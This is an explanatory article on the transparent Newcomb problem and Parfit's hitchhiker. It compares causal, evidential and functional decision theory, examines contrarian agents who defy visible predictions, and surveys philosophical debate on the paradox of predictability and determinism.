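# Predictions the agent can see: transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker

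## What are the transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker?

The transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. In both, before the agent chooses, someone predicts what she will do and acts on the prediction, and she learns what the prediction was. She learns it in the transparent Newcomb problem by seeing whether a glass box holds a million dollars, and in Parfit's hitchhiker by finding that she has reached town alive. Philosophers use the two problems to ask whether it makes sense to go through with a costly act that someone predicted, when the reward for it has already arrived.

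### Newcomb's problem, closed and open

According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, William Newcomb of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California invented the original puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first philosophical analysis of it in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in box B if the prediction was one-boxing, or left the box empty if it was two-boxing.

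| | Box B holds $1,000,000 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever box B holds, taking both pays $1,000 more. Yet people who take both will nearly always find box B empty, because the predictor is good at her job. How good varies with the telling. Nozick asked his readers to have "enormous confidence" in her, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put a number on it: she has been right 99% of the time. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Much of the later discussion of both problems starts from their versions.)

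The transparent Newcomb problem replaces the opaque box with a glass one. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). In their version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind *upon seeing that both boxes are full*. The original problem didn't need this condition, because the agent saw the same thing whatever the predictor had done. In the transparent version, the agent may see box B full or empty and may respond differently to each, but the rule depends only on the agent's predicted response to seeing it full.

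The idea of letting the agent look first is older than Drescher's glass box of 2006. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces it to Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a reprint of a 1978 essay. In their variant the second box stays opaque, but the subject takes its contents and learns what they are before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars as well. Greene also describes a version without boxes, in which a psychologist has paid a million dollars into your bank account if he expected you to refuse a thousand-dollar bill, and has paid in nothing if he didn't. He tells you which he has done before he offers you the bill.

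### Parfit's desert

The hitchhiker problem has a separate origin, in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down while he is driving through a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay now, but he promises to pay on arrival. The story includes no 99% accuracy figure, no stated sum of money and no danger of death.

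Parfit then supposes that he is "transparent, unable to deceive others", because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also supposes that he is "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, handing over the reward would be worse for him, so he would not do it. He knows this and cannot hide it, so the stranger does not believe his promise, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. He would have slept at home if he had been trustworthy.

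The word "transparent" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. Greene points out that in Parfit's discussion it describes an agent whom others can predict. In the transparent Newcomb problem, it describes a box the agent can see into.

Parfit was criticizing the Self-interest Theory, or S, on which each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, which is that his life go as well as possible for him. He calls a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when trying to achieve the aims it gives a person makes him achieve them less well on the whole. He sets aside cases caused by incompetence, such as a thief who keeps getting caught, and looks for cases in which a person never chooses the worse option but still does worse because of the kind of person he is. His earlier example, a writer who exhausts herself for her books, assumes that happiness is what makes a life go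 well, but the desert case does not.

Parfit argues that a self-interested man cannot decide to keep the promise, even though deciding this would get him home. The man knows that he will not pay when the time comes, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he can make the decision, he must believe that he is not wholly self-interested, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true.

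Parfit's conclusion is more modest than the later use of his story might suggest. He does not think the desert case refutes S, because S does not require anyone to be the kind of person who never knowingly acts against his own interests. If a man can become trustworthy and would do better that way, then under S he should. A bad result that comes from disobeying S is no objection to it, just as a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate is not at fault if the patient refuses and dies. But paying on arrival is still irrational under S, so a follower of S has good reason to make himself into someone who will act irrationally. Parfit separates the question of what sort of person to be from the question of what to do once home, and most of the later argument concerns the second question.

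### The driver who reads faces

Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with higher stakes and specific numbers. Their agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride into the city, but only if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this afterwards but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. To the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether she should pay once she reaches the city.

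In another version, from Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for studying fleeting facial expressions. He and the passenger are both perfectly selfish, and he asks whether she can honestly say that she will pay.

Both tellings have a small gap, because a lie detector would not catch a passenger who sincerely expects to pay but later changes her mind in front of the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares close the gap by assuming that their agents are clever enough to know what they would do in the city. Parfit's extra assumption about true belief also closes it. Yudkowsky's driver asks follow-up questions, including whether the passenger is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will probably think another in town. With the gap closed, the driver can predict from the passenger's face what she will do on arrival.

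### How the agent sees the prediction

In both problems, the agent infers the prediction from what she sees and what she knows of the predictor's rule. In transparent Newcomb, a full box B means the predictor expected her to leave the thousand dollars behind if she saw a full box. She now sees one, so the prediction is about the choice she faces. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver only takes people if she expects them to pay, so an agent who has reached the city can infer that the driver expected her to pay. Someone who woke up in the city with no idea how she got there couldn't infer this from being there.

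A visible prediction can also be wrong. With a 99% accurate driver, a few people who will never pay still get their ride.

### Are they the same problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems "precisely equivalent", so that a passenger who pays her driver makes the same choice as an agent who sees a full glass box and leaves the $1,000 behind. In his entry on the hitchhiker, Yudkowsky claims only that the problems are structurally similar if you value your life at $1,000,000.

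| | Transparent Newcomb problem | Parfit's hitchhiker, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who predicts | The person who fills box B | The driver |
| What she forecasts | Whether the agent would leave $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full | Whether the agent would pay $1,000 on finding herself in the city |
| What a favourable forecast brings | $1,000,000 in box B | Rescue, worth $1,000,000 |
| What reveals the forecast | The sight of a full box B | Being in the city |
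| Act that fulfils it | Taking only box B | Paying |
| Act that defies it | Taking both boxes | Walking away without paying |

The payoffs match too. With a full box B, the agent gets $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing. With an empty box B, she gets $1,000 if she takes both. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every outcome doesn't change which choice is better, and it leaves losses of $1,000, $0 and $1,000,000. These are the hitchhiker's outcomes for paying in the city, not paying in the city and dying in the desert.

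Transparent Newcomb has one outcome that Parfit's hitchhiker lacks. An agent who sees that box B is empty can still leave the $1,000 in box A and get nothing, whereas a hitchhiker whom the driver leaves behind never reaches the cash machine and so has no choice about paying. This difference doesn't affect the choice the two problems share, because the rule for filling box B ignores what the agent would do if it were empty. It does matter if the agent wants to defy whatever she sees.

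Many people still feel that they should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing. People vividly imagine the unclaimed money in one story and death in the desert in the other, and refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They infer that such intuitions deserve little trust. The dollar figures in their paper stand for everything the agent cares about, so they should already include guilt over breaking a promise to a rescuer. This is a reply to the objection that the promise is a real difference between the cases. On those terms, the two problems look equivalent except for the one extra outcome, though this doesn't yet settle which choice is correct.

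### Acts, policies and three decision theories

An *act* is what the agent actually does, such as taking both boxes or paying the driver. A *policy* specifies what she would do for each thing she might observe. For example, "take only box B if it is full, and take both boxes if it is empty" is a policy. The transparent Newcomb problem allows four policies, because the agent might see box B full or empty and has two possible acts in each case. She carries out only the half of her policy that applies to what she sees.

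The theories below all recommend the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, V is the value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed and *a* is the option she is considering.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. The agent maximises E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*), where "do" means that she imagines changing her act and everything it causes while holding the rest of the world fixed.

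*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news for the agent, given what she has observed. She chooses the act *a* that maximises E(V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*). This is an ordinary conditional expectation, so her act can count as evidence about things it does not cause.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory* (FDT), which recommends the output of the agent's decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The agent imagines the procedure giving a different output on the input *x*, and everything that depends on that output changing with it, including an accurate predictor's forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must agree on a sum although neither affects the other. They leave open how to establish in general what depends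 on what in this sense.

An agent is *updateless* if she chooses the policy that looked best before she made any observation, and sticks to it afterwards. The term comes from Wei Dai's 2009 "updateless decision theory", which FDT generalises, according to *Cheating Death in Damascus*. An updateless hitchhiker works out that the best policy includes paying on arrival, and she does not reconsider when she sees the city.

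In the original Newcomb problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes, while EDT recommends taking only box B, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. In the transparent version, an agent who sees the million already knows it is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, and both theories recommend not paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. FDT recommends taking only box B and paying the driver.

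All of this assumes that a reliable predictor can let the agent see her prediction. According to a comment under *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, a perfect predictor may be possible, but one who reveals information about her prediction often is not, because the agent can do the opposite. If an agent always does the opposite of the prediction it sees, could any visible prediction come true?

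## Can an agent make every prediction shown to it false?

An agent who always does the opposite of the prediction she sees will make every prediction false, however good the predictor is. This is clearest in a version of the transparent Newcomb problem with a simpler rule than the one Yudkowsky and Soares use. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box, with no condition about what she sees. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that some versions of the problem have this rule. The agent can then infer from a full box that she was predicted to one-box, and from an empty box that she was predicted to two-box.

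### Four policies and two predictions

The agent's policy is a function f from the prediction she sees to the act she performs. If she sees the prediction p, she does f(p), so the prediction is correct only if f(p) = p. A prediction that meets this condition is *self-consistent*, or in mathematical terms a fixed point of f. The table applies this test to the four possible policies.

| Policy | On seeing "one-box" (box B full) | On seeing "two-box" (box B empty) | Self-consistent predictions |
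|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxes | One-boxes | "One-box" |
| Always two-box | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | "Two-box" |
| Conformist | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Both |
| Contrarian | Two-boxes | One-boxes | None |

The contrarian's row proves that an agent can make every prediction shown to it false. She takes both boxes if the predictor fills box B, and only box B if the predictor leaves it empty. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent with this policy falsifies the premise that the predictor is highly accurate.

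The contrarian differs from an agent who always takes both boxes, although both would take the extra $1,000 when box B is full. The predictor can correctly predict the committed two-boxer by leaving box B empty, because she takes both boxes anyway. To make that prediction false, the contrarian has to take only the empty box B, so she leaves the $1,000 behind and gets nothing.

Someone who cares only about money therefore has no reason to be a contrarian. A commenter on LessWrong, the online forum where Yudkowsky and others worked out many of these ideas, suggested a motive. Suppose you find the predictor a little arrogant, and embarrassing it is worth more than $1,000 to you. Then you should take both boxes if box B is full, which gets you the money and embarrasses the predictor, and take only box B if it is empty.

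Commenters on LessWrong have been making this point since 2010. One observed that if the subject would two-box on seeing the million and one-box on seeing an empty box, no way of filling the box satisfies the conditions of the problem. Another noted that even a predictor that could perfectly simulate your brain would have a 0% chance of being right. A third noticed that the agent could do the same with opaque boxes, if a million dollars is heavy enough, by picking up box B, shaking it, and deciding from the weight.

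No prediction shown to the contrarian can be correct, because the contrarian will act to make it false. This problem differs from asking what happens if the player burns the boxes or walks out of the room, though some readers dismissed it as the same kind of quibble. A predictor could foresee that a player will walk out, leave a note in box A saying so, and be right.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the passenger can't make every prediction false. If the driver predicts that the passenger won't pay and drives off, the prediction comes true, because a passenger left in the desert can't pay.

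### Why a cleverer predictor does no better

Even a powerful predictor that foresees the agent's defiance cannot show her a correct forecast. Suppose the predictor simulates her. The simulated agent has to see something in box B, so the predictor tries a full box, and she two-boxes. The predictor changes its forecast to "two-box" and empties the box, but now she one-boxes. If it changes the forecast back to "one-box", it has to refill the box, and she two-boxes again.

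The predictor can learn all of f by running the simulation twice, once for each prediction. It then knows exactly how the agent will respond to either prediction, but it still has no correct one to show her. A faster computer wouldn't help, because it would produce the same two answers.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a mapmaker in the same position as the predictor. The mapmaker wants an accurate map of the final route of an unfinished road, but the construction team will see the map and build the road so as to disprove it. A better survey of the land won't help. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. The problem arises because the map influences the road, just as the predictor's forecast influences the agent's act.

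### How far the halting problem is a good comparison

Several people have noticed that the contrarian resembles a program used to prove that the halting problem can't be solved. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. *Physical unknowables* gives the standard proof, which starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. Someone could then write a program that takes the code of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program halts. It enters an infinite loop if the prediction is "halts" and stops at once if the prediction is "runs forever". When this program is given its own code, whatever the procedure predicts about it is wrong, so the procedure can't exist.

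This kind of argument is called diagonalization. *Undecidability everywhere?* traces it to Georg Cantor's proof that no numbered list contains every real number. Given any numbered list of real numbers, Cantor builds a number that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on down the diagonal, so it can't be on the list.

Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, retells the halting proof as a story about agents. An agent can defeat a hypothetical Universal Predictor that decides whether any program halts. She does this with a "diagonal step": she simulates the predictor, checks whether it reaches a verdict about her, and acts against the verdict. Nesov adds that she can do the same to more ordinary predictors, provided she knows how they work and has enough computing power to anticipate their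 conclusions.

In both the halting proof and the contrarian example, a program or agent gets a forecast about itself and does the opposite. The two arguments differ in several ways, though, and people who call them identical tend to overstate what the contrarian example proves.

The halting proof shows that no single procedure is right about *all* programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable. Every program either halts or doesn't, so for each one some procedure gives the correct answer, if only by luck. A comment under *Newcomb's paradox assumes the halting problem is decidable* objects on these grounds that Newcomb's problem only needs a predictor who can forecast the agent facing it, not every possible algorithm. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) constructs an agent who falsifies predictions about herself and concludes that, in general, no algorithm can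 predict how an agent will behave. This result is likewise about all agents at once, and it leaves open whether a given person standing in front of two boxes is predictable.

The contrarian also involves nothing undecidable. She always makes a choice, and the problem stays the same if she has to make it within an hour. Anyone can find out whether a program halts within a fixed time by running it for that long. Her policy has two entries, and the predictor can check both.

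Extra computing power can protect a predictor in the halting proof, but not when the agent can see the prediction. The program in the halting proof has to work out the verdict for itself, so it can't reverse the verdict of a predictor that is too powerful for it to simulate. A "halting oracle", an imagined device that correctly answers halting questions about ordinary programs, therefore leads to no contradiction, because an ordinary program can't run it. Against agents with limited time, the predictor needs much less power than an oracle has. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, notes that one agent can predict another with only a bit more computing power than the other has. For example, a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. With the glass box, the contrarian doesn't need to simulate the predictor. She can read the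 forecast off the box, and can reverse an oracle's forecast as easily as any other.

Finally, the halting proof shows that a certain procedure can't exist, whereas the contrarian's predictor may exist and work well. The same LessWrong comment says that a predictor faced with such an agent may understand her behaviour fully but be unable to express this, because it has to name one act. The comment then asks whether the predictor could announce how her act *depends* on the prediction, and warns that she might find a way to defy that too.

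### The agent who does as she is told

The conformist does the opposite of the contrarian. She one-boxes if the predictor fills the box and two-boxes if the predictor leaves it empty. Either prediction would come true, so the predictor can't be wrong. But her behaviour gives the predictor no basis for choosing between them.

A LessWrong commenter introduced her as a "tit for tat" agent, after a strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. A tit-for-tat player cooperates as long as the other player does and retaliates when the other doesn't. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she would treat a full box as cooperation and one-box in return, and she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one. The commenter pointed out that the predictor then needs some other basis for deciding whether to fill the box, which the problem doesn't supply.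 Drescher replied that his own version avoids this difficulty because its predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing the million.

The conformist is much less eccentric than the contrarian. She leaves the thousand dollars if box B is full and takes it if box B is empty. One commenter reported that many otherwise adamant one-boxers favour this policy when they first meet the transparent problem. MacDermott and colleagues also assume it when they calculate the winnings of an agent who has committed to one-boxing if she sees the million, since she remains free to take the thousand if she doesn't.

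Under the simple rule, such an agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000, and the predictor decides which. Calling this a prediction would be odd, since the predictor is in effect choosing her act. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general danger that a powerful predictor can control an agent by selecting among the predictions that would come true. They also point out that the agent determines her pattern of responses in the first place. If she always one-boxes, the only prediction that would be correct is the one that fills the box.

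The hitchhiker who pays on arrival is a conformist in this sense, because she pays if the driver takes her and doesn't if the driver leaves her. A driver who cared only about being right could leave every passenger in the desert and never be wrong. To get anyone home, the story needs not only accurate predictions but also a driver who wants the money, or a rule about whom to pick up.

### What contrarians do to a predictor's record

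Contrarians limit how accurate a predictor can be. Suppose a predictor must show a prediction to each of 1,000 agents, 20 of whom are contrarian. Those 20 will falsify whatever they see, so even if the predictor is right about the other 980, its accuracy is 98%. In general, if a fraction c of agents is contrarian, accuracy can't exceed 1 − c. So if a predictor always shows its prediction and is right 99% of the time, at most 1% of the agents it has predicted were contrarian.

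The usual story, in which the predictor is right 99% of the time, therefore allows for a few contrarians, because the 99% is an average over everyone who plays. The predictor is never right about a contrarian, so if she knows her own policy, the predictor's overall record gives her no reason to expect this prediction to come true.

An agent who tosses a coin also limits the predictor, but through randomness. One commenter imagined a coin that makes the agent one-box 60% of the time. If the predictor can't foresee the toss, it does best by forecasting one-boxing every time, which makes it right in 60% of cases, and hiding the forecast wouldn't improve this. The contrarian's behaviour isn't random, and the forecast fails only because she sees it.

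How many of the possible policies behave like this? Suppose there are n possible acts and the predictor announces one of them. The agent can respond to each of the n predictions with any of n acts, so there are nⁿ policies. To falsify a particular prediction, she can do any of the other n − 1 acts, so (n − 1)ⁿ policies have no self-consistent prediction. As a share of the total, this is

(n − 1)ⁿ / nⁿ = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

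For two acts the share is 1 in 4, the single contrarian row in the table. For three acts, as in rock-paper-scissors, it is 8 out of 27, or about 30%. One of those eight is to answer the prediction "rock" with paper, "paper" with scissors and "scissors" with rock. The share keeps rising slowly as the number of acts grows, reaching about 35% for ten acts and approaching 1/e, or about 37%.

The average number of self-consistent predictions per policy is one for any n, because each of the n predictions is self-consistent for 1/n of the policies. In the table, the conformist has two, the contrarian has none, and the other two policies have one each.

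These figures don't show that a quarter or a third of agents are impossible to predict openly, because the calculation gives every policy the same weight, as if agents chose their responses at random. Real agents have reasons for what they do. Most people in front of the boxes want the money, and the contrarian policy can cost them $1,000 with no gain except the pleasure of proving someone wrong. The share also depends on how finely one divides up the acts. If taking both boxes with the left hand and taking them with the right hand count as different acts, there are three acts instead of two, and the share rises from 25% to 30% without any change in the people. Finding out how common contrarians are would require observing agents who have seen predictions about themselves.

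### Letting the predictor fail or stay silent

Demski and Garrabrant sensibly conclude from the contrarian that either the predictor isn't accurate or it doesn't share its prediction with her. A LessWrong commenter added a third possibility, that the predictor cheats. Others had already imagined how it might do so, with Monopoly money in the full box or a bolt of lightning that strikes before the agent can choose. These stories preserve the predictor's record of accuracy by changing the problem, so they don't help anyone who wants to know what to do in the original one.

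Allowing the predictor to fail lowers its accuracy only slightly if contrarians are rare. Allowing it to stay silent seems more attractive, because its record can then be perfect. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents are contrarian, and the predictor recognises them and is right about everyone else. Its accuracy is 90% if it offers the boxes to all 1,000 agents and 100% if it turns away the contrarians. To keep its accuracy at least 99%, it can play with at most nine contrarians, since it would then be right 900 times out of 909.

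One commenter scoffed that they could match this kind of success by never offering anyone the deal. The commenter is partly right, because a predictor who chooses its own cases can have any record it likes. An agent therefore learns little from a 99% success rate unless she also knows whom the predictor turned away. Still, the commenter couldn't match a predictor who turns away only contrarians and is right about everyone else.

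According to MacDermott and colleagues, the philosopher C. J. G. Meacham restricts the agent instead, stipulating that agents may not follow policies of this kind. This makes the problem consistent, but only by excluding the agents that made it inconsistent. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change what the predictor forecasts, so that the circularity never arises.

A predictor can also make a prediction without showing it to the agent. The agent then has nothing to defy, and the predictor may be able to work out what she will do. Aaronson imagines that Alice predicts what Bob will do and seals her prediction in an envelope, which Bob opens only after he has acted. She could also send him a cryptographic commitment, a coded message that he can't read until she gives him the key. Either way, she can show him afterwards that she knew. Aaronson suspects that if Alice could do this reliably,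 Bob's view of himself would change as radically as if he had known the predictions in advance. An agent who makes every visible prediction false may be entirely predictable to someone who keeps the prediction hidden, which is why philosophers who discuss such agents, which they call counterpredictive devices, disagree about whether they threaten determinism.

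## Does an agent that defies predictions refute determinism?

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle and could calculate the whole future from them. Suppose this intelligence has to tell a counterpredictive device what the device is about to do. The device is built to make any such forecast wrong, yet determinism seems to guarantee that this one will be right. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Most of them keep determinism and give up some other assumption, but they disagree about which one.

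A counterpredictive device doesn't need a mind. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box that flashes its red light when given the prediction "green", and its green light when given "red". Syrakos's *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (2024) presents a short program that takes "true" or "false" as a prediction of its own output and then outputs the other. Both the box and the program are deterministic.

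### The assumptions that clash

The paradox needs five premises:

1. The world is deterministic.
2. A predictor inside the world can have complete information about some earlier state of it, and about the laws.
3. A predictor with this information can work out any later event.
4. A predictor that can work out an event can also announce it correctly beforehand, to anyone or anything.
5. Someone can build a device that always does the opposite of whatever prediction it receives.

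The first four premises imply that the predictor can correctly announce what the device will do, and the fifth implies that it can't. At least one of the five is therefore false. The box with two lights would be easy to build, so nearly everyone accepts premise 5. Most of the debate concerns premises 2, 3 and 4.

### A lamp and a hidden note

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton. A predictor must press one of two coloured buttons at 11:59, and at noon a sensor lights the bulb of the other colour. The example also works with a single lamp.

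Anna has to announce at 11:59 whether the lamp will be on or off at noon, by pressing a button marked "on" or a button marked "off". The circuit turns the lamp on if she presses "off" and leaves it off if she presses "on". Let P be her announcement and L the state of the lamp, with 1 for on and 0 for off, so that L = 1 − P. Her announcement is right only if P = L, which requires P = 1 − P, or P = ½. But P can only be 0 or 1, so her announcement is wrong whichever button she presses.

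Ben, who is watching, knows the wiring and knows that Anna presses "on" whenever she can't find a right answer. Before 11:59 he writes "off" on a slip of paper and puts it in his pocket. Anna presses "on" and the lamp stays off, as Ben predicted.

Ben predicted the lamp correctly without luck or a faster brain, and Anna could have done the same, since she knows her own habit. She could write "off" in her notebook and then press "on", so her written forecast would be correct even though her announcement was false. But if someone rewired the lamp to respond to Ben's slip instead of Anna's buttons, Ben would have the same problem she has.

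The lamp is therefore a counterexample to premise 4. Anna can work out what the lamp will do, but she can't correctly announce it to the lamp. Anyone who rejects a different premise instead has to explain why Ben succeeds with the same information.

### Scriven's version and the race to finish

The puzzle goes back to Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that a physical predictor can't predict its own future. Michael Scriven gave it its best-known form in a 1965 paper that claimed to find an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, explain that the agent in Scriven's version has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so she can work out the prediction without being told it and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that this shared information either implies the wrong choice or implies none.

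Rummens and Cuypers reject this conclusion. In a deterministic world, complete information implies the choice, even if a particular predictor can't derive it without making it false. In the lamp example, the wiring and Anna's habit together imply that the lamp will be off. The predictor fails, as Scriven says, but he is wrong to infer from this that the information contains no correct answer.

David Lewis and J. S. Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966. According to Rummens and Cuypers, they thought the paradox was about how fast the two parties can calculate. The predictor works out a forecast, the other person works it out too and plans to defy it, the predictor foresees this and secretly revises the forecast, and so on until the faster calculator wins. On this view premise 3 is doubtful, because the predictor may not be able to finish the calculation.

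This is a good objection to Scriven's version, where the person has to reconstruct the forecast. It doesn't work when the predictor has to announce the forecast at a fixed time, as Anna does. However quickly she calculates, the lamp has a minute to respond to the button. Rummens and Cuypers consider a predictor that waits until the other party has no time left to react. They say this hardly counts as prediction, and they rule it out by setting a deadline for the announcement.

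### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an *embedded* predictor, which is part of the world it predicts, from an *external* one, which knows everything about the world but never interacts with it. They give the embedded predictor unlimited information and computing power, so that a lack of either can't explain its failure.

Let U₀ be the initial state of the world, P the embedded predictor's announcement and A the act it is about. In a deterministic world, U₀ fixes both:

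P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

For the embedded predictor to be correct, P must also equal A. This adds a third equation but no third unknown, so there may be no solution. An external predictor's forecast P* isn't an event in the world, so requiring P* = A adds an unknown as well as an equation, and the requirement can always be met. A device also can't defy the external predictor, because if it did the opposite of P* while P* = A, its act would be the opposite of itself.

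Rummens and Cuypers therefore reject premise 4 for embedded predictors, but they think such a predictor can still know what will happen. If it has a default announcement for cases with no solution, as Anna does, it can foresee that the announcement will be false.

The strongest reply concerns the external predictor and comes from Victor Gijsbers's *The Paradox of Predictability* (Erkenntnis, 2021), which Takács summarises. Gijsbers points out that even a predictor outside the world has to reach its forecast by some procedure. If something inside the world can carry out the same procedure, it can work out the forecast without being told and then do the opposite. A world may or may not contain something that can do this. If it does, perfect knowledge of the laws and the initial state won't be enough to predict everything, so premise 3 is false. Gijsbers bases this argument on Turing's proof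 that the halting problem is undecidable, the diagonal argument that the contrarian resembles.

Rummens, one of the two original authors, answers in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022) that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but artificial, and that other cases of the paradox involve nothing undecidable. In the lamp case, for example, anyone who knows which button Anna will press can say what the lamp will do. Syrakos adds that the halting problem sets no time limit, whereas the paradox concerns events at a known time, such as the state of the lamp at noon.

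But Gijsbers's reply does weaken the distinction between inside and outside. Rummens concedes that external predictability isn't well defined and that it may be best to drop the concept. He also notes that an embedded predictor can store a correct forecast in its memory, where it is a physical event like any other, and that the problem arises only when the predictor reveals it. Ben is as much a part of the world as Anna is, and he succeeds because his forecast doesn't reach the lamp.

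### What an embedded predictor can know

Ismael rejects premise 2. She argues that nothing inside a world can have complete information about that world's state at any time. Under Newton's laws, you could know any number of facts about the past and still be wrong about the future, because there might be one more object whose pull changes the outcome. To be certain, you would also have to know that there are no other objects, and you can't learn this by collecting more facts.

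In special relativity the limit is sharper, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 18 million kilometres in a minute. Something that happens 17 million kilometres away at 11:59 could affect the lamp by noon, but Anna can't know about it when she presses the button. More generally, an event always has possible causes that an earlier predictor couldn't have known about.

This limit applies to the prediction of any event, so it doesn't explain what is special about a counterpredictive device. Ben doesn't have a complete inventory of the universe either. A burst of radiation could spoil his forecast, but he will nearly always be right, whereas Anna will always be wrong. Ismael explains this difference in the second half of her paper. The prediction is one of the causes of the event, and nobody has trouble predicting the device when someone else feeds it a prediction. This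 amounts to rejecting premise 4, which is enough to answer the argument in the case of the lamp.

Dorst raises a different objection to Ismael in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*: a predictor doesn't need to *know* the state of the world. Suppose it has found every particle in a Newtonian universe but can't be sure that it has found them all. It stops looking and guesses that it has. If the guess is right, it has all the information it needs, and we still have no explanation of why its announcement must be false. Dorst makes the same objection to the claim that an embedded predictor can't measure things precisely enough, since it might guess the exact values.

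Dorst's own solution also rejects premise 2, but its reason concerns the laws of nature. According to *Humeanism*, a law summarises the world's whole history and doesn't make anything happen. Dorst compares the laws to a melody, which depends on all of its notes. The predictor's announcement and the device's response are part of the history that the laws summarise. If a predictor derived an announcement from a supposed law and the device then made the announcement false, the supposed law was never a correct summary. The predictor can't even guess the laws correctly, because its guess helps to determine what they are.

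On the rival view, the laws exist already and govern what happens. Dorst illustrates this with a stone tablet on which God has written everything that will happen. Suppose you read on the tablet which light the device will turn on. I feed your prediction to the device, and it turns on the other light. You must have misread the tablet, however carefully you checked it, and Dorst thinks the rival view can't explain why.

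Dorst's solution has a serious drawback. The laws must still be open when the predictor guesses, so Dorst has to assume that the future doesn't exist yet, and admits that at least one version of this view seems to conflict with some of our best physics. Dorst also grants that the situation is logically impossible on any view, and that there may be nothing more to explain, which is the position of the philosophers Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin. Dorst still prefers an explanation, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true.

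A simpler explanation is that the predictor can't do what Dorst's argument assumes, which is to calculate correctly from its correct guesses and then announce the result. Anna may have guessed the laws and the state of the world perfectly, but to calculate what the lamp will do, she has to include her own announcement, which is supposed to be the result of the calculation. No result is consistent with the wiring, so she can't both finish the calculation correctly and announce what it gives. A complete tablet would likewise have to record your announcement as well as the light, and no text could be correct if you always announce what you read on it and the device always works. So we don't have to suppose that you misread the tablet or that the laws are still open.

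### An impossible instruction

Syrakos thinks the paradox shows nothing about determinism. He imagines a row of five dominoes, with a heavy block that fits into either of two slots next to the last one. When the first domino falls, the others fall too, unless the block is in the near slot, where it props up the last domino. You have to predict whether the last domino will fall. You put the block in the near slot to predict that it will fall, and in the far slot to predict that it will stand.

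Your prediction will always be wrong. Syrakos suggests describing the task without the word "predict". You have to arrange things so that either the block is in the near slot and the last domino falls, or the block is in the far slot and the last domino stands. The dominoes make both impossible. You know exactly how they work, but you can't carry out the instruction. Syrakos therefore rejects premise 4, because being able to work out what will happen doesn't include being able to announce it by an action that prevents it.

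He also thinks it misleading to blame the device, since any object can be counterpredictive if the rule for indicating predictions is perverse enough. In the lamp example, if Anna swaps the labels on the two buttons and leaves the wiring alone, every announcement she makes will come true.

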